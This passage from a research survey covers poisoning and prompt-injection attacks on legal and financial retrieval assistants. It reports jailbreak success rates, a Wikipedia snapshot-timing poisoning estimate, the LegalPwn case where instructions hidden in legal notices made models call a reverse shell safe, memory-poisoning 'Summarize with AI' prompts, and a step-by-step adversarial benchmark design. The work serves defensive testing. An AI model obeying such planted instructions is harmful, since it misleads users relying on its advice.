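|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten categories | Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| All ten categories | Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Criminal and economic | Tree search | 11.5% | 2.9% | 11.3% |
| Criminal and economic | Persuasion | 4.9% | 0.5% | 15.7% |
| Decision and cognitive | Tree search | 5.0% | 5.9% | 10.9% |
| Decision and cognitive | Persuasion | 2.5% | 0.6% | 8.2% |

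The criminal and economic category includes fraud and white-collar crime. On white-collar crime alone, the two attacks together succeeded 31.7% of the time against Fable 5.1. The decision and cognitive category is less useful here because it groups legal advice, financial advice and market manipulation with medical advice and psychological manipulation. Psychological manipulation had a success rate of 45.6% against Fable 5.1.

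Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst overall, so a firm can't assume an update will be at least as safe as the version it tested. The size of the difference is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two.

Fable 5's low attack success rates also need careful interpretation because it returned an empty response to 44% of the attack prompts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among prompts that received a response, tree search succeeded about equally often against Fable 5 (9.7%) and Opus 4.8 (10.1%). Persuasion still worked much less often against Fable 5 (0.7%) than against Opus 4.8 (3.1%) or Fable 5.1 (9.5%). The study didn't include legitimate requests, so it didn't measure how often Fable 5 would leave those unanswered too.

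All these rates are far below the 79% that Cheng and colleagues reported for Claude Sonnet 4, but the tests differ too much for the gap to show how much safer Anthropic's models have become. Cheng and colleagues used a conversation designed for finance and a single judge. Franco's attacks refined individual messages, covered every kind of harm, and counted as successful only if four out of five judges agreed. Running the financial conversations on the newer models would give a much better comparison, but nobody seems to have done it.

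### From harmful requests to harmful documents

A financial agent can place trades or move money, so it can cause harm without anyone asking it to do something improper. Some tests still start from improper requests. Dimino and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Z. Li that red-teams financial agents, testing governance protections with prompts about market manipulation, insider trading, regulatory evasion and breaches of privacy. *FinVault* (2026) places agents in simulated environments that carry out their actions, so testers can check what an agent did as well as what it wrote.

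*AutoRedTrader* (2026) tests trading agents without making an improper request. It feeds them invented financial texts with small changes in sentiment, framing or emphasis, and measures how they respond in a simulated market. Training a model to refuse misconduct would help little here, because the agent's job is to read the news and trade on it.

This kind of attack could affect more than one firm. If many trading agents read the same news feed, one planted story could lead them all to make the same trade. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of security in published designs for trading agents, reports that such agents already manage real money. It also reports that in June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission about herding among AI traders.

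The prompt-only tests therefore cover only part of the risk to a system with retrieval. They are useful for a firm worried that its own staff or customers will ask for help with misconduct, but the same model may behave differently once it has documents in its context. An, Zhang and Dredze found that retrieval can weaken refusals even when the documents are safe. Retrieval could also make refusals more common. In Kucherenko and colleagues' test on real legal documents, the closest of these studies to a legal retrieval system, Llama 3.1 refused more than half of the English documents once the user mentioned a court.

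The persuasion that worked in LJ-Bench and against Fable 5.1 could come from a document instead of the user. A planted memo might describe an improper transaction as already approved by the compliance department, and an employee who asked an innocent question could then receive improper advice. None of these tests includes that case. *Profit Is the Red Team* similarly argues that a fixed list of prompt attacks is too narrow for agents that rely on retrieved content. It proposes training an opponent to make as much profit as it can from the agent, without specifying which attacks to use.

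A model's refusal rate is an even weaker measure of its resistance to poisoned facts. A buyer who asks how long she has to sue is making a legitimate request that the model has no reason to refuse, so a model that refuses every harmful request in a jailbreak test could still give her a false time limit from a planted article.

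## Evidence from deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the false text themselves, usually in a test corpus or directly in a model's context. Evidence from outside the laboratory is patchier and falls into three grades. An attack is demonstrated if researchers have made it work on a real model or product, and observed if someone has caught other people using it. An attack is suspected if people have the means and motive to carry it out but nobody has traced a wrong answer to it.

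### How much of Wikipedia could an attacker change?

Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. The estimate comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), a study of the data that developers use to train models. The researchers estimated how often a malicious edit would get into one of Wikipedia's downloadable copies before an editor removed it. They made no edits themselves, and the figure does not mean that 6.5% of articles contain malicious text.

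Developers usually take Wikipedia's text from periodic copies, called snapshots, because the site forbids automated collection of its live pages. Software makes a snapshot of the English edition twice a month, taking nearly a day to work through the articles in a fixed order. An attacker can therefore predict when the software will reach a particular article, usually to within about 30 minutes, and insert malicious text just before. Even if an editor removes the text soon afterwards, it stays in the snapshot.

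The estimate combines the timing of snapshots with 18 months of records showing how quickly editors reverse changes:

$$A(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\big(1-p_{\mathrm{rev}}(\hat t_i+a;\ t_i^{\mathrm{high}})\big)\big(1-\mathbb{I}[\hat t_i+a>t_i^{\mathrm{low}}]\big)$$

D is the set of articles, t̂ᵢ is the predicted snapshot time for article i, and a is the amount by which the attacker shifts every edit. The researchers knew only that the true snapshot time lay between t_low and t_high, so they counted an edit only if it was made before t_low, and assumed it had to survive until t_high. If those limits are 14:00 and 14:50, an edit at 13:50 has to survive for an hour. About 32% of reversed edits last that long, so the article adds 0.32 to the sum. An edit at 14:10 adds nothing, although it might have been made before the snapshot. With the best choice of a, the average over all articles is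 6.5%.

The same method gave estimates of 0.95% to 25.3% for other languages, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers expect blocked accounts and limits on rapid editing to keep real attackers well below these rates. However, the estimates assume one attempt per article, so an attacker who kept trying on a single article could do better.

A RAG system that loads a Wikipedia snapshot would also load any false text in it, and would keep that text until the operator loaded a newer copy. The figure doesn't apply directly to a publisher's database of statutes, which the public can't edit, but the delay between a source and its copies still matters. If a law firm copies a judgment on Monday and the court corrects it on Tuesday, the firm has the wrong text until its next update.

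One remedy in the study is to hold back each snapshot while editors check it. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. A legal publisher could do the same with little harm for most documents, but its users would see changes in the law a day late.

The study also showed that an attacker could poison image datasets by buying domains. Many of these datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains have expired. The researchers bought several and recorded hundreds of downloads that they could have poisoned, but served no false content. A legal assistant that fetches pages from a list of trusted websites could have the same weakness if a law firm on the list closed and someone else bought its domain.

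### Instructions disguised as legal notices

In 2025, the security company Pangea demonstrated an attack it calls LegalPwn. In *Abusing Legal Disclaimers to Trigger Prompt Injections*, its researchers hid instructions to the model in text that resembled legal boilerplate, such as a copyright notice, a confidentiality notice or terms of service. The task was code analysis, not legal work. They asked 12 models to analyze a program containing a reverse shell, which lets an outsider control the machine. The hidden instruction was to call the program safe.

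They ran five tests:

| Hidden text | Standing instructions to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | None | Every model flagged the program as malicious |
| Same instruction in a legal notice | None | Several models called it safe |
| Same instruction in a legal notice | Review code and warn of security problems | Some models improved and others got worse |
| Same instruction in a legal notice | Put security first, even if told to ignore it | One successful attack |
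| More elaborate instruction in a legal notice | All three versions | More successes, though few with the strongest version |

The attack worked on two products that programmers use. Google's Gemini CLI recommended running the malicious program, and GitHub Copilot described the program as a calculator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Microsoft's Phi 4 and Llama Guard 4 resisted the attack in every test.

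The difference between the first two tests suggests that the legal notice mattered, but it doesn't show that legal language was the reason. The notices also included orders to obey and to keep the notice secret, which the plain instruction did not. A fairer comparison would have put the same orders in a notice with no legal content. Pangea doesn't say how many times it ran each test. It sells a filter called AI Guard, which it says caught every attack, but it reports no test of how often the filter flags harmless notices.

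That omission matters most for lawyers, because contracts, emails and court papers are full of genuine confidentiality notices and disclaimers. A filter that flagged such wording would flag much of a law firm's files. In Norland, a builder could hide an instruction in the confidentiality clause of a contract that he has to disclose to his customer's lawyers. Pangea's results show that some 2025 models might have followed it, but the company did not test retrieval or legal questions.

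Hidden instructions in court filings, such as the white text mentioned earlier, have been suspected but not observed. A court or law firm could look for them by comparing the text its software extracts from a document with the printed page. That check would miss an instruction in visible text, such as one in a long disclaimer that nobody reads.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

The clearest observed case of businesses trying to influence AI assistants involves the memory that some assistants use to store facts and preferences between conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

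Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance and legal services. One prompt asked the assistant to treat a financial blog as its main source on cryptocurrency and finance. Microsoft gives no example from a legal services company and doesn't say how many of the 31 were in law or finance.

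All the companies were legitimate businesses. Some may have seen the buttons as ordinary marketing, since free tools for making them are advertised as improving a site's visibility in AI answers. But users who click the buttons have agreed only to a summary.

This differs from poisoning a corpus because the instruction arrives through the user's own request and the company doesn't need to plant a document, but the effect could be similar. If an assistant's memory lists the Norland builder's website as an authority on construction law, the assistant may give his article more weight than the statute in later conversations. The stored memory would work much like the false endorsements in AuthChain, except that it could apply to every page on the site. Microsoft points out that this could include comments left by strangers.

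Microsoft counted attempts and did not report how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants stored the instruction, or how many later answers changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Microsoft makes one of the assistants and sells the security software it recommends for finding these links, so it has a commercial interest in both the threat and the remedy. Most assistants let users view and delete stored memories, so users can check for these instructions themselves.

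### Did the Pravda network seed chatbot answers?

The best-known suspected case of large-scale poisoning is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Researchers agree that chatbots have cited these sites, but disagree about whether the network's operators set out to influence chatbots and whether they succeeded.

In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, wrote that the network was deliberately infiltrating the material chatbots retrieve. Their full report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database (2025), describes a test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. For each claim, they asked a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a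 question written to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a very different result. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots in Manchester and Bern, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in each city. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claims. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to Pravda sites mainly to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search finds whatever else exists.

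In a third audit, *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) questioned four chatbots in five languages about the war in Ukraine and counted citations rather than false claims.

| Audit | Chatbots | Answers | Repeated or supported a false claim | Linked to a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 10 | 450 | 34% | 12% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 | 416 | 5% | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 4 | 300 | Not measured | Two links in total |

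The first two audits reported fairly similar rates of links to Pravda pages, but differed much more on how chatbots handled the false claims. Scoring explains part of this gap, because Sadeghi and Blachez counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious. They also designed a third of their questions to produce misinformation, and some of these included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. They did not publish separate figures for each chatbot or type of question, so nobody outside NewsGuard can tell how much these choices affected the results.

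The link counts also suggest that the Pravda network was not the source of all the false answers. About 151 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to a Pravda story that spread one, and some of those 56 answers debunked the claim. Two of the ten chatbots don't cite sources, which accounts for some of the difference. In other cases, the chatbot may have found the claim elsewhere, since the network mostly copies material from Russian state media and other outlets.

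Alyukov and colleagues base their explanation on which prompts produced Pravda links. They used three prompts about widely debunked claims, five adapted from the NewsGuard audit, and five about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, and collected 32 answers to each. Pravda links appeared in none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims, 14 of the 160 answers to the NewsGuard prompts, and 20 of the 160 answers about details found only in Pravda stories. Nearly all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot, and only four of the 34 answers with links used them to support a false claim.

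Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful manipulation would have produced links across all kinds of prompts. That is a reasonable test of whether the network had changed what the models learned in training, but a weaker test of attacks on retrieval, where a planted text needs to outrank only the other texts on the same subject. An attacker could therefore choose subjects with few reliable sources, and the results would look just like a data void. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone could create a void artificially. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, also treats accidental exposure and deliberate seeding as separate causes that can both occur.

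The evidence of intent is circumstantial. Sadeghi and Blachez point to the network's output of about 3.6 million articles in 2024, its use of search engine optimisation, and its tiny readership, with fewer than 1,000 monthly visitors to one English-language site. Publishing so much for so few readers would make more sense if the operators wanted machines to read it. Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference that Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But their report names a Crimean company, TigerWeb, as the network's administrator and gives no evidence that Dougan runs it. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic, wrote only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

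The Pravda network's material has reached collections that AI systems use. In March 2025, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, by the disinformation research group DFRLab, reported 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, including 922 links on Russian-language pages, 580 on Ukrainian and 133 on English. DFRLab describes some of the patterns as strategic, but many of the Ukrainian pages documented Russian military losses, an odd subject for a pro-Kremlin campaign to promote. Ordinary editors may have cited the sites because they looked like local news, and a link to one of them doesn't mean that the sentence it supports is false.

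Later tests found fewer Pravda links. Maristany de las Casas found two, although 18% of answers cited some Russian state-attributed source. That share ranged from 11% for neutral questions to 24% for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. An informal check published in November by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found no Pravda sources, but its author calls the result anecdotal. The chatbots may have improved, or the tests may have asked about subjects with better coverage.

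For a legal assistant that searches the web, the cause of a data void may matter less than its subject. Plenty of reliable pages explain a country's main time limit for contract claims, but only one or two may cover a new local building rule. The Norland builder's article would be much more likely to be retrieved for a question about the local rule, and so would a mistaken blog post. Adding reliable pages on neglected subjects would help against both, much as extra correct texts weakened most attacks in RAG Security Bench.

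### Invented cases in signed court orders

False legal authority has already appeared in court documents, apparently without an attacker. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), decided by the Court of Appeals of Georgia, a woman had asked a trial court to reopen her divorce. She argued that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before serving the papers by publication, a substitute for delivering them to her. The trial court denied her request in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases.

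The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order, and she had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. On appeal, she submitted a brief in which 11 of 15 case citations were invented or irrelevant. She cited one of the invented cases to support her request for legal fees. The appeals court suspected that she had used generative AI but made no finding on who or what put the false cases in the order. It cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined her $2,500, the maximum allowed.

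The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, notes that judges in many American state courts commonly rely on lawyers to draft orders. A false citation in a draft can therefore become part of a judge's decision if nobody checks it.

The same thing happened in a murder case, *Payne v. State* (Supreme Court of Georgia, 2026). A prosecutor had filed a brief citing non-existent cases and then largely drafted the order that denied the defendant a new trial. According to the ABA Journal, she acknowledged using AI to draft the order. The court vacated the order and suspended her from appearing before it for six months (Bloomberg Government, 2026). A month later, the Court of Appeals found at least one invented case in another order drafted by a lawyer, in a dispute involving a school district. Berman (2026), in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, quotes the judges' complaint that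 they had to remind lawyers and lower courts of their duties "yet again".

These orders could bring fake cases into a RAG corpus. A language model invents a case, a lawyer copies it into a draft order, and a judge signs the order. A legal publisher or law firm then adds the order to its collection. When someone asks a similar question, the retriever finds the order because it covers the same subject, and the model repeats the invented case with a real court document as its source.

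The provenance checks described earlier would not stop this, because the order comes from the court and nobody has altered it. A system would have to check each case the order cites. It would also need to know that a higher court had cancelled the order, and that cancellation may be recorded only in a separate document.

A court decision that exposes a fake citation could itself mislead a retrieval system. In *Shahid*, the Court of Appeals of Georgia quotes the lawyer's description of an invented 2009 case, *Johnson v. Johnson*, including its supposed holding on fees. In the next paragraph, the court says it can't find the case. If the software split the opinion between those two paragraphs, one chunk would contain the fictional case and its holding without the court's correction, and its source would be a genuine appellate decision. A question about recovering legal fees after a divorce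 appeal could easily retrieve that chunk. Keeping quotations and the court's response in the same chunk would prevent this error.

New judgments can also enter a database before editors have checked them. The LexisNexis copy of the Court of Appeals of Georgia opinion has a notice that the text is the first available from the court, that LexisNexis has not yet reviewed it, and that the publisher will add its citation analysis later. A RAG system that used the text immediately would not have that analysis, and a chunk might omit the notice.

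Judges have signed orders that cite invented cases, but the spread of those cases into a legal research product, and from there into someone's advice, is only suspected. Many trial orders never reach the main research databases, so the cases may be more likely to spread through a firm's own files or a large collection of court records. A dishonest lawyer could also exploit this deliberately by adding a false case to a draft order, although the other side would have a chance to object and the lawyer's name would be on the draft.

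### Why incident reports can't give a rate of attack

The number of reported incidents depends on how much people use a system and how often they notice an attack, as well as on how often attacks happen. In a simple model,

$$R=N\times a\times d$$

where R is the number of reports, N is the number of answers a system gives, a is the share affected by an attack, and d is the share of those attacks that someone detects and reports. Suppose that two Norland law firms each receive 10,000 answers and report three attacks. If the first firm detects every attack, its rate is 0.03%. If the second detects one in a hundred, it has had 300 attacks, a rate of 3%. The reports alone can't distinguish the two firms, and a stealthier attack would produce fewer of them.

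Lawyers are probably poor at detecting these attacks because legal tools also give wrong answers without any attack, as Magesh and colleagues found in 2024. A lawyer who finds a false citation would probably blame the model before suspecting that someone had planted it. In *Shahid*, even an appeal court that had the filings did not determine how the false cases got into the order.

The evidence in this section also counts different things:

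| Evidence | Grade | What researchers or courts counted | What a rate would also need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia snapshots | Modelled, no edits made | Edits that would survive until a snapshot | How often people try, and how many false edits a RAG system retrieves |
| LegalPwn | Demonstrated | Models that called a malicious program safe | Any use by real attackers |
| Planted recommendations | Observed | 50 prompts from 31 companies | Clicks, stored memories and changed answers |
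| Pravda network | Links observed, intent suspected | Answers to questions that researchers chose | The questions ordinary users ask |
| Invented cases in Georgia orders | Observed, with no known attacker | Orders that somebody challenged | All the orders that lawyers drafted, and how many entered a corpus |

Incident registers add their own errors. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that gives the number of companies as over 50, but Microsoft had found about 50 prompts from 31 companies. The people who maintain registers also have to decide what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database groups the reports about the Pravda network under a single incident, although the network published millions of articles. The total number of entries in such a register therefore has no clear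 meaning.

Searching a defined collection for signs of an attack gives better evidence. The paper that gives the Wikipedia estimate also reports a search of this kind for the expired-domain attack. The search covered every domain that hosted more than ten images in a dataset of about 3.3 million captioned images, and looked for domains where both the owner and the pictures had visibly changed. The only match was a reseller that had replaced the images with an advertisement, and there was no sign of poisoning.

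A legal publisher could similarly take a random sample of its documents and compare each one with the court's or parliament's original. That would estimate, within a margin of error, the share of documents in the collection that were altered. The comparison would not catch the Georgia orders, because the false cases were in the originals.

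## How to build an adversarial benchmark for a legal or financial retrieval system

No study described so far tests a legal retrieval system from planted authority to final advice. RAG Security Bench and SafeRAG test attacks on complete systems, but neither is designed around the question of which law applies. A law firm or bank could build such a test largely from parts of existing benchmarks. The design below uses 200 test questions and reuses the example of the Norland builder and his false three-year limit.

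### Step 1: Describe the attacker

A success rate is of little use unless readers know what the attacker was able to do. Xu and colleagues propose that researchers publish a short card with every result. The table shows a completed card for the Norland builder.

| Item on the card | Entry for the Norland builder |
|---|---|
| Where the attacker acts | The corpus, through public web pages that the assistant indexes |
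| Where the defence acts | After retrieval, on the ten passages fetched |
| Aim | A false answer (three years instead of six) |
| Target | Any question about contract time limits, in words he has not seen |
| Knowledge and access | Can question the assistant, but can't see its retriever or its list of documents |
| Budget | Three web pages and 500 trial questions |
| System under attack | Exact versions of the retriever and model, the chunk size, ten passages per question |
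| Assumptions | The assistant indexes new pages within a week |
| Adaptation | Knows how the defence works, but not its secret keys |
| To report with the success rate | Accuracy without an attack, added delay, margin of error |

The choice of target affects the rest of the design most. Only one of the 15 evaluation studies in the survey focuses on questions or records that the attacker does not know beforehand, and it measures leaks of private documents rather than false answers. A legal benchmark therefore has to test for false answers to questions the attacker has not seen.

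Two studies may not be comparable even when both include a completed card. An attack that used three pages may look weaker than one that used thirty only because it used fewer pages. The tester should therefore set several page limits in advance, such as one, three and ten, and report a result for each.

### Step 2: Freeze the corpus

The tester should save a fixed copy of the documents and questions before designing any attack. Otherwise the tester can too easily drop awkward questions after seeing the results. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), which studies a system that answers questions about UK building regulations, follows this order. The researchers recorded a hash for each official document, fixed 150 test items before the first attack, and ran every attack on a separate copy of the index.

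To work out the right answers, the tester needs a record of each legal document's jurisdiction, the court or body that issued it, the dates it was in force, any later decision that overruled it, and where the copy came from. Running the test with and without showing these labels to the assistant would show how much they help it.

Two public benchmarks could supply the documents. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) uses a guide to criminal law for judges in Victoria, Australia. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses Canadian court and tribunal decisions.

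| | Legal RAG Bench, Butler and Butler | CanLegalRAGBench, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 4,876 passages from one guide | 588 decisions from many courts and tribunals |
| Questions | 100, which experts wrote by hand | 532, which a language model wrote from real cases |
| Answers | From experts, with one supporting passage each | From law students and a paralegal, with the relevant decisions |
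| Main gap for testing attacks | One jurisdiction, and no courts that disagree | Scoring largely ignores dates and the rank of courts |

The Canadian collection is the better base for attacks on authority, because it contains decisions from several provinces and a tester can add the missing dates and court levels. The Victorian guide would suit a smaller first trial, but the cases it describes are already reconciled, so an assistant has few chances to pick the wrong one.

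Zhao and colleagues also found that the usual way of scoring retrieval can penalize good results. Several decisions can support the same answer, but a system loses marks for finding one that is missing from the official list. Experts who reviewed the results for 30 questions found many such decisions. In a test of attacks, this scoring error could make a planted text appear to have displaced the only true source when another had also been retrieved.

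For a financial version, the record should include the company, reporting period, currency, unit, filing date and whether a later filing corrected the figures. One possible base is FinQA, a public set of questions about financial reports. *MIRAGE* (2025) used it in a poisoning benchmark alongside biomedical papers and dated events. Another is FinAgentBench, which has over 18,000 samples that experts selected from American company filings of 2023 and 2024. Each sample is one long prompt, but *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval* (2026) describes how to separate the prompts into questions, documents and relevance labels.

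The tester should also split documents the way the real product does. According to *Confundo* (2026), existing attacks work only when the planted document is short enough to escape chunking, so a test that skips chunking can misjudge the danger. Chunks of identical length can also reveal planted texts by their length, as Kumar and Sahaym (2026) note in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* about their own legal corpus, which they cut into pieces of exactly 150 words.

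### Testing every retriever with every model

Legal RAG Bench is most useful for its method. Butler and Butler used a full factorial design, running all six combinations of three retrievers and two language models on the same 100 questions. This let them average each retriever's score over both models and each model's score over all three retrievers. Average correctness ranged from 74% to 94% across retrievers, but only from 80.7% to 82.3% across models.

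The best retriever was Kanon 2 Embedder, from Isaacus. Butler and Butler disclose that they founded Isaacus and that it paid for the benchmark. Zhao and colleagues found that Kanon 2 did slightly worse than the other embedding models on the Canadian decisions, so its large lead may not carry over to other collections.

The design also shows when a result depends on which retriever is paired with which model. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.2 lowered the share of answers that the retrieved passages supported by 9 or 10 points with two of the retrievers, but made no detectable difference with Kanon 2. An attack's success could easily depend on the pairing too, and a tester who tried only one retriever with one model would miss this.

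Butler and Butler then sort the failures. They call an answer a hallucination if the retrieved passages do not support it, even if it is correct. A wrong answer that the passages do support is a retrieval error if the labelled passage is missing from them and a reasoning error if it is present.

Tests of attacks need one more category. When an assistant repeats the three-year limit that the builder planted, a retrieved passage does support its answer. The original scheme would count this failure as a retrieval error or a reasoning error, depending on whether the true statute was also retrieved, and would not show that a planted text caused it. The tester should count such answers separately and record whether the assistant also retrieved the true source.

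### Step 3: Choose the attacks

The table lists seven kinds of attack to include, with a financial counterpart for each.

| Attack | Legal version | Financial version |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | A fictional judgment that sets the limit at three years | A fictional company filing |
| Changed holding | A real judgment with the outcome reversed | A real annual report with one figure changed |
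| Repealed law | An old statute without the notice of its repeal | Accounts that the company later corrected |
| Wrong jurisdiction | A neighbouring country's limit, with the country's name removed | A subsidiary's profit, presented as the whole group's |
| Slanted commentary | A builder's guide that omits an exception for hidden defects | An analyst's note that omits a company's debts |
| Embedded instruction | Hidden text in a contract that tells the assistant to leave out the time limit | Hidden text in a results presentation that tells it to leave out a loss |
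| Induced refusal | A false notice that nobody should rely on the statute | A false notice that the company has withdrawn its accounts |

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) describes several ways to invent authorities and change holdings. Its benchmark, PARCEL, contains 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court, modelled on the explanations that lawyers put in brackets after a citation. Demir and Canbaz made false claims by reversing the outcome, changing a condition, swapping one name or statute for another from the same decision, or attributing the majority's view to a dissenting judge. They made unsupported claims by adding a precedent the court never cited, an argument it never addressed, or a plausible detail missing from the decision. A tester could make the same changes to whole documents.

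Lawyers should record the right answer and the attacker's answer for each question before the test. They should also identify a document in the corpus that exposes the planted text, such as the official statute or a later judgment. If they can't find one, the item belongs in a separate group that tests provenance checks. Some of the altered acts in LEGAL-LINK-EU may belong there.

Slanted commentary doesn't lead to a single wrong answer that the tester can check for, so lawyers would have to judge whether the advice left out something important. Embedded instructions and refusals also need their own scoring. The tester should report each attack separately, because an average could hide a complete failure on repealed law behind good results on embedded instructions. A firm that also wants one overall figure could weight the failures by severity, as some financial jailbreak tests do.

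Scoring financial answers requires a tight numerical tolerance. OpenExempt, a bankruptcy benchmark described under step 8, accepts amounts within 5% of the right one. That is reasonable for its purpose, but if an attacker changed a net income of $2.5 billion to $2.4 billion, the false figure would be 4% off and count as correct under that rule.

### Step 4: Include real changes in the law

The tester should pair each false change with a true one, as in LexGuard's paired cases, so that a system can't pass by ignoring every amendment. For example, the corpus for one question might contain the builder's article about an invented reform, while the corpus for its partner contains an article in the same style about a real reform to the time limit for building defects, backed by an official notice.

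Suppose there are 100 such pairs. Assistant A rejects 95 of the false reforms but accepts only 20 of the real ones. Assistant B rejects 70 of the false reforms and accepts 90 of the real ones. Assistant A looks much safer in an ordinary test, which includes only the attacks. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, A passes at most 20 pairs and B passes at least 60.

The benchmark should also vary the facts in each question. Zhao and colleagues had a language model write eight variations of each question. Four kept the facts but changed the focus or the kind of person asking, and four changed one small fact that might call for different cases. A tester could reuse these variations, but a lawyer would need to confirm which changes alter the answer, since the model was told only that they might.

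### Step 5: Measure retrieval and adoption separately

An attack can fail at retrieval or at generation, and an operator learns something different about the system from each failure. The tester should therefore report measures of retrieval separately from measures of the answer, as *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) does.

Suppose that the assistant retrieves a planted text for 160 of the 200 questions. It gives the attacker's answer to 72 of those 160, and to 2 of the other 40. The attack success rate is

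$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{72+2}{200}=37\%$$

Retrieval succeeded 80% of the time, and the model then gave the attacker's answer in 45% of those cases. Multiplying the two rates gives only 36% because it leaves out two wrong answers the model gave without the planted text, which may be ordinary mistakes.

With 200 questions, chance alone could move the result by several points. The usual approximation for a 95% interval, with p for the success rate and n for the number of questions, is

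$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=0.37\pm0.067$$

or about 30% to 44%. This assumes that the questions are independent. If they were really 50 groups of four similar questions, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would carry about as much information as 80 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 26% to 48%. Kumar and Sahaym deal with repeated runs in a similar way. They ran each question five times, but resampled whole questions when calculating uncertainty, so that the repeats did not pass for new evidence.

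The tester also needs to know how often the assistant gave the attacker's answer before the attack. If it did so for 8 of the 200 questions, or 4%, the attack raised the rate by 33 percentage points. Because both runs use the same questions, the tester should compare the two answers to each question. If all eight answers stayed the same, 66 others changed to the attacker's answer, and the 95% interval for the increase is about 26 to 40 points.

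It would also help to divide the 160 questions by whether the assistant retrieved the true statute as well. Suppose it gave the attacker's answer to 30 of the 100 questions where it retrieved the statute (30%) and to 42 of the 60 where it didn't (70%). Retrieving the statute more often might then prevent many of the failures, though the 60 questions could also be harder for other reasons.

A defence can lower the attack success rate by making the assistant useless. In the table below, the first two rows continue the example, and the third adds a filter that removes most documents, including genuine ones.

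| 200 questions | Correct | Attacker's answer | Other wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 164 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Attack | 100 | 74 | 16 | 10 |
| Attack with the filter | 60 | 0 | 10 | 130 |

A filter can cut the attack success rate to zero and still leave the assistant giving fewer correct answers than it did with no protection. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* argues that a zero success rate is evidence of detection only if the researchers also report refusals. The tester should also run the filter on the clean corpus. *CamoDocs* (2026), a study of planted documents that imitate ordinary ones, found that removing many documents as a defence can make a system much less useful on questions that depend on retrieval.

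A legal benchmark should also record which sources each answer cites. *MIRAGE* counts how often the system retrieves the planted document and how often it cites it. A lawyer who sees the builder's website cited may catch the error, but is less likely to if the assistant attributes the false limit to the real statute.

### Step 6: Hold back questions and let the attacker adapt

Developers who look at the test questions while building a defence can accidentally fit it to them. Kumar and Sahaym split each set of 100 questions into 40 for training a detector, 20 for setting its threshold and 40 for the final test. With only 40 test questions, a 37% success rate would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Using 200 test questions at the same proportions would require 500 questions in total.

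In law, it is safer to keep all the questions about a rule in the same group. If questions about Norland's contract limit appeared in both the training and test groups, a detector could learn to flag any text that mentions three years. It would then do well on the test but miss a false rule about tenancy deposits.

An attacker knows which rule he wants to falsify, so the tester can give him that rule and a few sample questions. Lawyers who have not seen his poisoned texts should then write the final questions. Some should depend on the rule without naming it, for example by asking whether a customer should accept a settlement four years after the work went wrong.

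The attacker should also be able to study the defence. Xu and colleagues recommend giving attackers every detail that is not secret and testing each defence separately. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own detector this way. Their attacker could submit up to 500 versions of a document and learn whether the detector accepted each one, and 97.7% of the attacker's documents got past it. They therefore do not claim that the detector works as a defence.

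To keep the final result unbiased, the tester can let the attacker and defender take turns adjusting their methods on the practice questions, then freeze both methods and run the held-back questions once. If either side changes anything after seeing those results, the next test needs new held-back questions.

### Step 7: Check the graders
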